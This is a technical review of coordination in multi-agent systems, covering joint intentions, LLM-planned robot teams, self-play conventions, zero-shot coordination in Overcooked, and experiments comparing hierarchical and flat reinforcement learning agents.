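Agents that can communicate do not have to guess what their teammates are doing. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997) describes STEAM, a system in which some operators belong to a team instead of an individual. When agents select a team operator, they form a joint intention, and each then chooses its own steps to support it. Only a team operator can change the team's shared record of the situation, so one member cannot decide alone that the task is over. In the theory behind joint intentions, a member who finds that the task is finished or impossible must tell the others before giving up on it, so if Ann runs out of onions, she must tell Ben.

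A related approach uses commitments with deadlines. Decker and Lesser (1995), in *Designing a Family of Coordination Algorithms*, argue that no single way of coordinating suits every environment, so they built a set of mechanisms that each respond to a particular feature of the tasks. Agents describe their tasks in a language called TÆMS, which records relations such as one task enabling another. Because Ann's "put" enables Ben's "pick", she would commit to finishing it by a deadline, and he would plan around it. If two agents could each do a job, a different mechanism assigns it to one of them so that they don't both do it.

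In *Hierarchical Planning about Goals and Commitments*, Telang, Meneguzzi and Singh represent agents' promises to one another in the HTN, so a planner can reason about them along with other tasks. These promises help only if the agents keep them. Fernandes and Sardinha tested an *Overcooked* agent that announced its subtasks but changed them so often that the announcements seem to have weakened players' bond with it.

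### Robot teams with a language model in charge

Writing a multi-agent library by hand takes a lot of work, so several recent systems have a language model divide the task and a formal planner work out the steps. They use classical planners, which have no HTN methods, so the only hierarchy is the model's division of the task.

*TWOSTEP*, by Bai, Singh and colleagues, starts with a planning file for one agent and uses a language model to suggest what a helper could do. To boil potato slices, for example, the model might suggest that the helper fill the pot and heat the water while the main agent slices the potato. The planner solves the helper's part first, then plans the main agent's part from the resulting state. Every plan in the tests reached its goal. With four agents, planning took up to 64.7% less time than planning for a single agent, and execution took up to 13.2% fewer steps. In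 a highly sequential blocks puzzle, however, planning for all the agents together sometimes gave shorter plans, since there was little work to divide among them.

*Hierarchical LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework with Prompt Optimization for Multi-Robot Task Planning* (Kawabe and Takano, 2026) uses three layers of language models. The top layer splits up the instruction, the middle layer assigns the parts to types of robot, and the bottom layer writes a planning file for each robot. If a plan fails, the models rewrite their own prompts and try again. The full system completed 84% of tasks, compared with 47% without the rewriting and 25% with a single model in place of the layers. Retrying raised the average time per task from 32 seconds to 173.

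In one example, the task was to put a tomato in the fridge. The first plan failed because the fridge was closed, so the system had a second robot open it. The second plan failed because that robot then stood in the doorway. The system added an instruction to move out of the way after opening the fridge, and the third plan worked. The planning files had no fact for whether one robot was blocking another, so no planner working from them could have prevented the second failure. The shared instructions now contain a rule much like an HTN method (open, move aside, put), but it is written in prose that a model may or may not follow.

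*EmboTeam* (Zeng, Wang and Li, 2026) focuses on execution. For each step, a language model fills in a form with the robot, the conditions, the action, the effect, the signals to wait for and the signal to send when done. A planner checks that each step is possible. The system then looks for steps scheduled too early, robots that need the same object or space, and steps that undo conditions other steps need. Each robot follows a behaviour tree that waits for its signals, checks its conditions, acts, and confirms the effect before signalling. If a signal doesn't arrive within a time limit, the whole team stops.

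Both 2026 systems use GPT-4o, and their developers compared them with LaMMA-P, a 2025 system that also combines a language model with a planner. The table shows the share of simulated household tasks that each completed:

| Type of task | LaMMA-P | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly independent subtasks | 93% | 95% (Kawabe and Takano) |
| Six or more dependent subtasks | 77% | 84% (Kawabe and Takano) |
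| Vague instructions | 45% | 60% (Kawabe and Takano) |
| Long tasks, independent parts | 14% | 71% (Zeng and colleagues) |
| Long tasks, dependent parts | 10% | 38% (Zeng and colleagues) |

The last two rows come from a harder benchmark, which averages 14.6 subtasks per task, compared with 6.6 in the easier one. It has only 21 tasks of each type, so 38% means eight tasks. When Zeng and colleagues removed the signals between robots, their system completed two of the 21 dependent tasks, the same number as LaMMA-P, and the number of independent tasks it completed fell from 15 to 10. Newer models would surely divide the work better than GPT-4o did, but robots would still need some way to know when another has finished.

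### How trained policies come to agree

Self-play settles the same questions without anyone writing down an answer. Suppose the top and bottom counter squares are equally good. Ann puts her onion on the top one with probability $p$ and otherwise on the bottom one, and Ben waits at the top one with probability $q$. The hand-off succeeds if they choose the same square, which happens with probability

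$$J = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

The derivative of $J$ with respect to $p$ is $2q - 1$. If Ann starts at 50% and Ben happens to wait at the top 55% of the time, training pushes Ann towards the top. Once she favours it, the derivative for Ben, $2p - 1$, is also positive, so training pushes him the same way until both always use the top square. If Ben had started at 45%, they would have settled on the bottom one. The result is a convention, a way of acting that works only because both follow it.

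Each cook's network still has to learn from a reward that depends on both cooks. Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) handles this with an extra network, the critic, which estimates the team's expected return from the whole state during training. If a hand-off leads to a better return than the critic estimated, each cook's policy shifts towards the actions it just took. The cooks don't need the critic after training. It makes learning more stable, but it doesn't make one convention more likely than another.

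Conventions of this kind can support complex teamwork. In 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions at *Dota 2*, a game between two teams of five heroes. Five copies of one network each controlled a hero, with no channel for messages between them. OpenAI trained the network mostly against itself for ten months. Each hero's reward was $(1-\tau) r_i + \tau \bar r$, a mixture of its own reward and the team's average. The designers raised $\tau$ during training so that the heroes learned basic play before they learned to play for the team. People also joined OpenAI Five as teammates in exhibition games, so self-play can produce agents that people can play with, though an exhibition is a poor measure of how well they cooperated.

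Training can also make a policy easier for teammates to interpret. Yang, Borovikov and Zha (2020), in *Hierarchical Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Skill Discovery*, had agents in a simulated team sport choose among a few numbered skills and keep each one for several steps. A separate network, the decoder, tried to tell from an agent's movements which skill it was using. The agents' reward for carrying out a skill was

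$$R_L = \alpha R + (1-\alpha)\, p(z \mid \tau)$$

where $R$ is the team's reward over that stretch of play and $p(z \mid \tau)$ is the probability the decoder gives to the correct skill $z$ after seeing the movements $\tau$. The weight $\alpha$ starts at 1 and falls as the team improves, so agents learn to be useful before they learn to be distinctive. With teammates they had not met in training, these agents did better than flat ones. The skills have no names until a person watches them and supplies some, but a coach could still tell an agent which one to use.

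### What happens with a new partner

If Ann from one training run is paired with Ben from another, they have a 50% chance of using the same square. If a kitchen offers ten such choices, and each run settles them at random, two runs agree on all ten about once in a thousand pairings. Only some mismatches make the pair fail. Pairs also fail when they reach unfamiliar positions. For example, a pair that always uses the top square has never learned what to do with an onion on the bottom one. Gessler and colleagues found that unfamiliar positions cause most of the failures in the original *Overcooked*.

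Methods for zero-shot coordination address agents' reliance on one convention, their trouble with unfamiliar positions, or both. Fictitious co-play trains an agent with varied partners, which keeps it from relying on one convention and exposes it to many more positions. But all the partners learned by the same algorithm, and people may do things that none of them did. Gessler and colleagues address unfamiliar positions directly by training from a wider range of starting situations. Training in many randomly generated kitchens has a similar effect, since a habit tied to one layout doesn't help in the next.

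Other-play, a method from 2020, deals with arbitrary choices. Suppose the top and bottom squares of the kitchen are mirror images, and the middle square is 10% slower for both cooks. During training, other-play randomly flips one cook's view of the kitchen. Two cooks who prefer the top square then meet only half the time and score 0.5 on average, while two who use the middle square always meet and score 0.9. Cooks in separate training runs therefore all learn to use the middle square. Other-play requires the symmetries to be specified in advance, and it doesn't help when options differ slightly but people treat them as equivalent.

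OvercookedV2 makes the problem harder by giving the cooks different information. If only Ann can see whether the order is for onion or tomato soup, she has to tell Ben through her actions, perhaps by standing near one end of the counter. Either end could stand for onion, so two separate training runs may produce opposite codes. If Ann and Ben come from two such runs, Ben makes the wrong soup every time, and he would do better by guessing. Training on a wide range of situations had nearly solved the original game, but Gessler and colleagues found that it was not enough here. They concluded that agents need to adapt during play, for example by switching codes after two wrong soups.

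A written library does not remove this difficulty. Two agents with the same file will agree on any code it defines, but a person who has never read the file will not know the code, just as an agent from another training run would not.

### The same hand-off going wrong

Suppose Ben is an agent that plans with the "pass" method, and Ann is a person who likes to work ahead. She puts a dish on each of the three shared squares and goes back for an onion. Ben needs her to pass him the onion so he can fill the pot. His planner tries each square, but "put" fails because all three are taken. The planner has no other method, so it returns no plan and Ben stands still, even though he could move one of the dishes to a counter on his own side.

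His operators are enough to do this, but the library lacks a method that calls for it. Someone can add one, such as "clear a square, then pass", or allow the planner to insert extra "pick" and "put" steps, as Pantůčková and Barták's planner does. A planner like ChatHTN could ask a language model, though this would take a few seconds in the middle of a game. The failure is at least easy to locate, since the search stopped at a known task and a known condition. A network trained from many starting situations would probably have encountered a full counter in training and learned to clear it.

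Now suppose Ben is a network from a single self-play run in which onions always arrived on the top square, so he has learned to face that square and wait. Ann puts her onion on the bottom square. Ben can see it, but training gave him no reason to connect an onion there with the pot, and what he does next depends on how his weights respond to an input they never trained on. He may keep waiting, like the partner that froze in Paleja and colleagues' case study.

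The planning agent can handle this version because "square" is a variable in its method, so the bottom square fits as well as the top one. The network gives no error signal, so its designers see only a low score and have to watch the game to find out why. They can then train it with partners who use all three squares, which should correct this habit, but they will not know which other habits it has until it plays with a partner who does not share them.

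## Task hierarchies and flat policies compared in experiments

Invented kitchen examples can show how each kind of agent fails, but measuring how often they fail takes experiments. Most experiments that compare a hierarchy with a flat policy involve a single agent. In theory, an agent with a hierarchy should learn faster but may never reach the best behaviour.

### What a fixed hierarchy gives and costs

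A hierarchy shortens the chain of decisions between an action and its reward. If a soup takes 60 timesteps to make, a cook choosing among six basic actions at each step has about 5 × 10⁴⁶ possible sequences. A cook who instead makes nine choices among six macro-actions, such as "pick up an onion", has about 10 million. The shorter chain also makes it easier to work out which decision earned the reward, because many learning methods pass information about a reward back one decision at a time, and there are nine decisions instead of 60.

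The drawback of a task hierarchy is that it restricts what the agent can do. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) defines two kinds of optimal policy under such a restriction. A hierarchically optimal policy gets at least as much reward as any other policy the hierarchy allows. A recursively optimal policy only needs to do each subtask as well as possible for that subtask, given how the subtasks below it are done.

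Dietterich's example is a robot that starts in the left of two rooms, must reach a goal in the right one, and loses a point per move. The hierarchy has two subtasks, "leave the room" and "go to the goal". There are two doors. Suppose the robot starts three moves from the lower exit and five from the upper:

| Door | Moves to leave the room | Moves from there to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
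| Lower | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Upper | 5 | 2 | 7 |

The best way to complete the subtask "leave the room" on its own is through the lower door, so the recursively optimal policy takes nine moves. The hierarchically optimal policy takes seven, as does the best flat policy. But if the designer had supplied only a subtask for leaving by the lower door, even the hierarchically optimal policy would take nine.

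The designer can correct the recursively optimal policy by penalizing the robot six points for ending at the lower exit and two for the upper, but this requires knowing in advance what the robot is supposed to learn. Dietterich still chose recursive optimality for MAXQ because a subtask learned without regard to its context is easier to reuse elsewhere.

A planner with accurate operators can avoid this loss. If SHOP2's optional search for better plans finishes, it will have compared complete plans, so it would choose the upper door whenever its methods allow both doors, but it cannot find a plan that the methods leave out. The loss returns when the lowest-level steps are separately trained skills. A cook whose "fetch an onion" skill was rewarded only for short routes will take the corridor her partner needs, even if a route two moves longer would let both pass.

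Finishing each subtask before choosing the next has a cost of its own. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, worked out an example on a grid where chance affects the moves. The table gives the expected number of moves to the goal:

| | Finishes each subtask | Chooses again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Controller trained to finish subtasks | 12 | 11 |
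| Controller trained to choose at every step | 14 | 8 |

Letting the original controller reconsider its subtask at every step saves one move, and retraining it to do so saves three more. A controller trained to reconsider but then made to finish its subtasks performs worst. Liu and Jing therefore suggest committing to subtasks while collecting experience, which helps exploration, and reconsidering at every step afterwards. They prove that reconsidering is at least as good as committing in hierarchies with two levels. In deeper hierarchies it can hurt performance, because subtasks may have different rewards from the tasks above them.

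An HTN agent that follows its plan until something fails belongs in the left column, and a behaviour tree that rechecks its conditions at every tick belongs in the right column. The choice is less clear for teams because the proof does not cover a partner who tries to anticipate the agent.

### Where the faster learning comes from

Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a simulated four-legged robot on four tasks, such as walking round a U-shaped corridor and pushing a block to a target. Hierarchical agents, whose upper level chose a new subgoal or skill every ten steps, did well, while flat agents made almost no progress. The researchers then tested which parts of the hierarchy mattered.

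In the first experiment, a flat "shadow" agent was trained alongside the hierarchical one, with 30% of its training data taken from the hierarchical agent's experience. Once the shadow agent also learned from rewards added up over three steps, it did about as well as the hierarchical agent on three tasks and slightly worse in the corridor. So making decisions in terms of subgoals gave little extra advantage when good data was available.

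The researchers then gave flat agents two ways of exploring that imitate a hierarchy. In one, a second policy that heads for random positions takes over for several steps at a time. In the other, five policies trained on the same reward take turns at random. Each method matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks, but the two methods fell short on different tasks.

Nachum and colleagues concluded that hierarchy helped mainly by improving exploration. However, each of their flat agents used several networks during training, so it was not quite a single policy, and merging the networks into one made results worse. The experiments also did not test whether skills carry over to new tasks, which is one of the main arguments for a skill library.

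In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play the dungeon game *NetHack*, using a controller that mixes several reward functions to steer the lower-level policy. The gains came from exploration rather than long-term reasoning.

Exploration cannot be the whole explanation, because hierarchical agents also do better than flat ones when they learn only from recorded data and never explore. In one maze task in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* (Zhou and Kao, 2025), a leading hierarchical method reached the goal 90% of the time, compared with 16% for a similar flat method. Zhou and Kao point to two causes for the gap.

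One cause of the gap is that good and bad actions are hard to tell apart when the goal is distant. With a discount of 0.99 per step and a reward of 1 at the goal, moving one step closer raises the expected return by about 0.009 when the goal is ten steps away, but by only 0.0014 when it is 200 steps away. A small error in the estimated return hides such a small difference, and a nearby subgoal makes the difference larger. The other cause is that recordings are much more likely to contain a good action for a nearby goal than for a distant one. A flat agent that used subgoals only to judge its actions reached 55%, so the first cause accounts for part of the gap.

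Zhou and Kao then trained a flat policy to pursue distant goals by imitating a policy trained on nearby goals. Across 20 sets of recordings, it matched or beat the best existing methods, including hierarchical ones. In these tasks, subgoals were needed only during training.

Flat methods may do worse on harder tasks. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained standard flat methods on up to a billion recorded steps for four difficult simulated robot tasks. Performance often levelled off far below 100%, and all of these methods failed completely on the hardest task, which involves moving many cubes. A network 35 times larger did not solve it either.

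Adding up rewards over several steps helped flat agents on many of the tasks. But to make any progress on the cubes, agents generally needed a two-level policy, with one level choosing subgoals and the other choosing movements. No method mastered all four tasks. Park and colleagues did not test a flat policy trained in Zhou and Kao's way, so such a policy may also work on the cubes.

In *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals*, Ahuja, Kopparapu and colleagues (2023) trained a hierarchical agent and a flat agent on the same data. They recorded pairs of people solving puzzles in a 3D world, where one person gave instructions and the other carried them out. The hierarchical agent had one network that issued instructions in English and another, trained beforehand and then frozen, that followed them. The flat agent had to predict the instructions as an extra training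 task. It learned the two easy puzzles but neither of the hard ones, while the hierarchical agent learned all four. Because the lower network was frozen, the two levels could not develop a private code, and people could still understand the commands.

Hierarchies also seem to help on real robots. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) compares a flat network, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements, with systems that add a second model above it as a planner. Over five trials with a real robot, the best hierarchy placed 12 of 15 fruits correctly, a simple hierarchy placed 9, and the flat network placed 3. The gap between the two hierarchies could easily be chance. The flat network trailed the best hierarchy by much more, but structure was not the only difference between them, because the best hierarchy also had a planner with general knowledge and a program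 that detected success.

### Several agents, and four things that can differ

There is less evidence from experiments with several agents, and the causes of their results are harder to identify. A hierarchical agent may outperform a flat one because of its structure, but also because someone gave it knowledge that the flat agent had to discover, because it observed more of the game, or because it trained on more or better-chosen experience. CoWork-X, which uses a language model to rewrite an HTN between games, was never compared with a trained flat policy.

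Three other systems did:

- SOMARL, which Mu, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Task Network Planning for Facilitating Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built around an HTN planner.
- The game agents that Hösch, Sestini and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games*, tested at Electronic Arts.
- Co-π-tree, the *Overcooked* policy described in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*.

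| System | Was an HTN tested? | Knowledge supplied | Information | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOMARL | Yes, written by hand, to guide trained networks | Subgoals and their order | Positions of both agents | Same for the lower networks as in one rival |
| Electronic Arts agents | No, a behaviour tree and a language model | Tactics, as rules or in a prompt | Flat agents saw less | 30 million steps for the flat policy, 10 million for each of four skills |
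| Co-π-tree | No, a decision tree | Rules of the game, ready-made movement | Whole kitchen visible to everyone | Ten rounds of revision, no network training |

### An HTN planner as a guide to exploration

Mu and colleagues chose games in which agents can easily get a low reward and miss a higher one. In FindTreasure, one agent must stand at a lever so that the other can pass into the next room. Reaching the treasure there gives each agent 100 points, while a trap gives 3 and ends the game. In MoveBox, two agents carry a box to a target worth 100 points to each agent, but a closer area gives 10 and ends the game. Some versions add a key worth 5 points that opens another passage.

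Agents that learn by trial and error tend to find the trap first. They have then earned 10 points but never 100, so training makes them better at reaching the trap. When the key lay just in front of the trap, agents trained with every method except SOMARL learned to take the key and walk into the trap.

SOMARL starts with a tree of subgoals that the researchers drew by hand, such as "one agent at the lever, the other in the passage". They translated the tree into HDDL, the planning language described earlier, and matched each method to a skill that the agents would learn with MAPPO. Each game then goes as follows:

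1. The planner finds a path through the subgoals to the goal.
2. A controller gives the agents the matching skills one after another.
3. The agents earn a bonus of about 5 points for each subgoal they reach, and use it to train the skill.
4. The planner counts the bonuses each skill has earned when it plans the next game, so it comes to favour routes that the agents can complete.

Mu and colleagues compared SOMARL with nine standard MARL methods, a method that picks subgoals from past experience, and a neural hierarchy with the same subgoals and lower-level training as SOMARL. In MoveBox, only SOMARL reached the target consistently. In FindTreasure, it learned faster and more steadily than the others and reached the highest final reward. The paper shows these results only as curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to state.

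The nine standard baselines had no subgoals, so SOMARL's advantage over them mostly shows the value of prior knowledge. The neural hierarchy is a more informative comparison because it had the same subgoals but had to learn their order, which SOMARL's methods specify. SOMARL's advantage over the neural hierarchy therefore comes from knowing the order, planning with it, or both.

The HTN was also very simple. Each method replaces a task with a single other task, so a plan is a path up the tree, no task is split into parts, and no work is done in parallel. A short program that listed the subgoals in order might have guided the agents equally well. Removing the bonus for each subgoal made SOMARL clearly worse. A flat policy with the same bonus might have done equally well too, and comparing SOMARL with one would have been a fairer test of whether the hierarchy itself matters.

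This is still direct evidence that a written hierarchy can help agents learn to cooperate when useful rewards are rare, and it fits Nachum and colleagues' account of hierarchy as an aid to exploration. We can infer little from it about learned libraries, since people wrote this hierarchy and trained networks chose every move.

### A hand-written tree, a language model and a flat policy

In the game that Hösch and colleagues built, two teams of two fight over a zone. A team wins by holding the zone for eight seconds in total, and it loses half its progress whenever a member dies. The game is a draw if neither team has won after 60 seconds.

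The experiment compared three kinds of team. One followed a hand-written behaviour tree with fixed priorities: retreat when health is low, hold the zone, fight visible enemies, and otherwise head for the zone. Its two agents shared a record of which one was holding the zone, so that the other could guard it. In another team, the language model Gemma 3 27B chose one of four trained skills (navigate, combat, secure, retreat) for each agent about twice a second. In the flat team, each agent ran a copy of one network trained with PPO on the whole game.

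| Match (1,000 games each) | First team won | Second team won | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour tree against flat policy | 72.2% | 16.8% | 11.0% |
| Language model against flat policy | 67.0% | 19.2% | 13.8% |
| Behaviour tree against language model | 51.5% | 46.4% | 2.1% |

The difference in the last row is not statistically significant (p = 0.103), though that does not prove the two are equally good.

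The flat agents fought best, killing about 2.1 opponents for each death, compared with 0.9 for the language model's agents and 0.4 for the tree's. They lost because they neglected the zone, and their reward helps to explain why. During training, a flat agent earned 0.05 for each point of damage it dealt, 3 for each kill and 10 for winning. In the test games it typically dealt 240 points of damage, which would have earned 12, more than the 10 for winning. A flat policy with a better-designed reward might have played for the zone.

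The flat agents also had less information. Each saw 20 numbers describing its own surroundings, including the direction of its teammate and of the nearest visible enemy, but not its teammate's health or the team's progress towards eight seconds, both of which the language model saw. An agent cannot judge when to risk its life for the zone without knowing how close its team is to winning.

Training also differed. The flat policy trained for 30 million steps, half against copies of itself and half against a simple scripted team. The four skills trained for 10 million steps each, 40 million in total, in practice scenes designed for them. The totals are similar, but a skill that only has to learn how to retreat gets far more relevant practice than a policy that has to learn everything.

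Hösch and colleagues present the language model as a way to avoid writing rules by hand, but its prompt told it when to use each skill and that one agent should guard while the other holds the zone. Both hierarchical teams therefore started with much of the behaviour tree's tactical knowledge, which the flat team had to discover. The experiment shows that skills plus good tactical advice beat this flat policy, but not how much the hierarchical structure itself contributed.

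Fifteen people also played against all three kinds of team, with 90 games per opponent. The language model's team won 25.6% of its games, the behaviour tree 13.3% and the flat policy 1.1%. The tree won about half as often against people as the language model did, although it had a slight edge when the two played each other. Several players noticed that the tree's agents always went for health packs at the same point. The exact gap is uncertain because the same few people played every game, but the tree's weakness is plausible because an opponent that follows fixed priorities is easy to exploit.

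The same regularity could be a strength in a teammate, but the study did not test this because nobody played alongside these agents. Nine of the 15 players chose the language model's team as the most human-like, although its average human-likeness rating was below the middle of the scale.

### Written rules with unfamiliar partners

Co-π-tree tests cooperation with new partners. GPT-4o writes two decision trees. The first predicts what the partner is doing, and the second uses that prediction to choose a macro-action, which ordinary code turns into moves. The system tries each new version with a partner and keeps it if it scores at least as well as the best so far. After ten rounds, the policy runs without a language model.

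The researchers tested it in five *Overcooked* kitchens, in both player positions, with partners left out of its training. It had the highest score in eight of the ten settings. They report an average reward 35.4% above the baselines, but this compares Co-π-tree with the average of eight rivals, some of them weak. Averaging the published scores over the ten settings gives a clearer picture:

| Agent | Average, all ten settings | Forced Coordination, player 0 | Forced Coordination, player 1 |
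|---|---|---|---|
| Co-π-tree | 153.6 | 62.7 | 35.6 |
| Co-π-tree without revision | 142.1 | 66.8 | 35.8 |
| CausalPlan, which calls a language model during play | 144.4 | 64.3 | 34.5 |
| COLE, the best trained network on average | 119.2 | 40.0 | 41.3 |
| Population-based training | 101.2 | 21.3 | 61.3 |
| Average of the eight rivals | 113.5 | 39.4 | 34.3 |

Co-π-tree outperforms the best trained network by about 29% and CausalPlan by 6%. Its main advantage over CausalPlan is speed, since it doesn't call a language model while playing.

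The row without revision shows the score of the first tree, written before the system had seen a single game. This tree already scored well above every trained network and had about two thirds of Co-π-tree's final lead over COLE. That part of the lead comes from GPT-4o's knowledge of cooking games, the rules and examples in its prompt, and the hand-written code that handles movement, rather than from learning through play. A network trained by reinforcement learning normally has to learn all of this.

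The trained baselines also use methods from 2023 or earlier. Gessler and colleagues trained flat agents from a wider range of starting situations, and these agents averaged 140 points with unfamiliar partners in Counter Circuit, where Co-π-tree scored about 117. The two scores are not directly comparable because the partners differed, but a newer flat policy would probably narrow or close the gap with Co-π-tree.

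The tree did badly on Forced Coordination. In the second position it scored 35.6 points, less than two soups are worth, while population-based training, which trains a group of agents together, scored 61.3. The result is noisy, and the population-trained network scored only 21.3 in the other position. Still, it is plausible, as the researchers suggest, that a tree revised with one partner can adapt to that partner's habits, such as when to leave an onion on the counter, and then do poorly with a partner who has different ones. If so, writing the policy as readable branches did not prevent it from learning a private convention, as policies trained by self-play do.

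The readable form had a clear practical benefit when the researchers moved finished trees to kitchens they had not been written for. Several scored nearly as well as a tree made for that kitchen. A self-play network kept little of its score, and in some kitchens it could not run because the size of its input depended on the map. The trees transfer because their conditions refer to things like "a pot is not full", and separate code finds the route. An HTN written in the same terms should transfer too, but the researchers did not test one.

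Twenty volunteers, nearly all new to the game, also played with the agents. Co-π-tree had the highest average in all five kitchens, although not every difference was significant. Using the predictions about the partner helped when the agent played with people but not when it played with AI partners. With AI partners, a variant that wrote the prediction tree but ignored its output when acting averaged 154.9.

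These results seem to contradict Paleja and colleagues' study, in which a neural teammate beat trained decision trees. Their network learned by fictitious co-play, and a network of the same kind averaged 108.6 in the Co-π-tree tests, far behind the tree. Both kinds of tree chose among macro-actions, so their form was similar. The main difference was that reinforcement learning found Paleja and colleagues' branches by trial and error, whereas a language model wrote Co-π-tree's branches using prior knowledge of the task. How well a tree performs compared with a network therefore seems to depend more on the knowledge that goes into it than on its being a tree.
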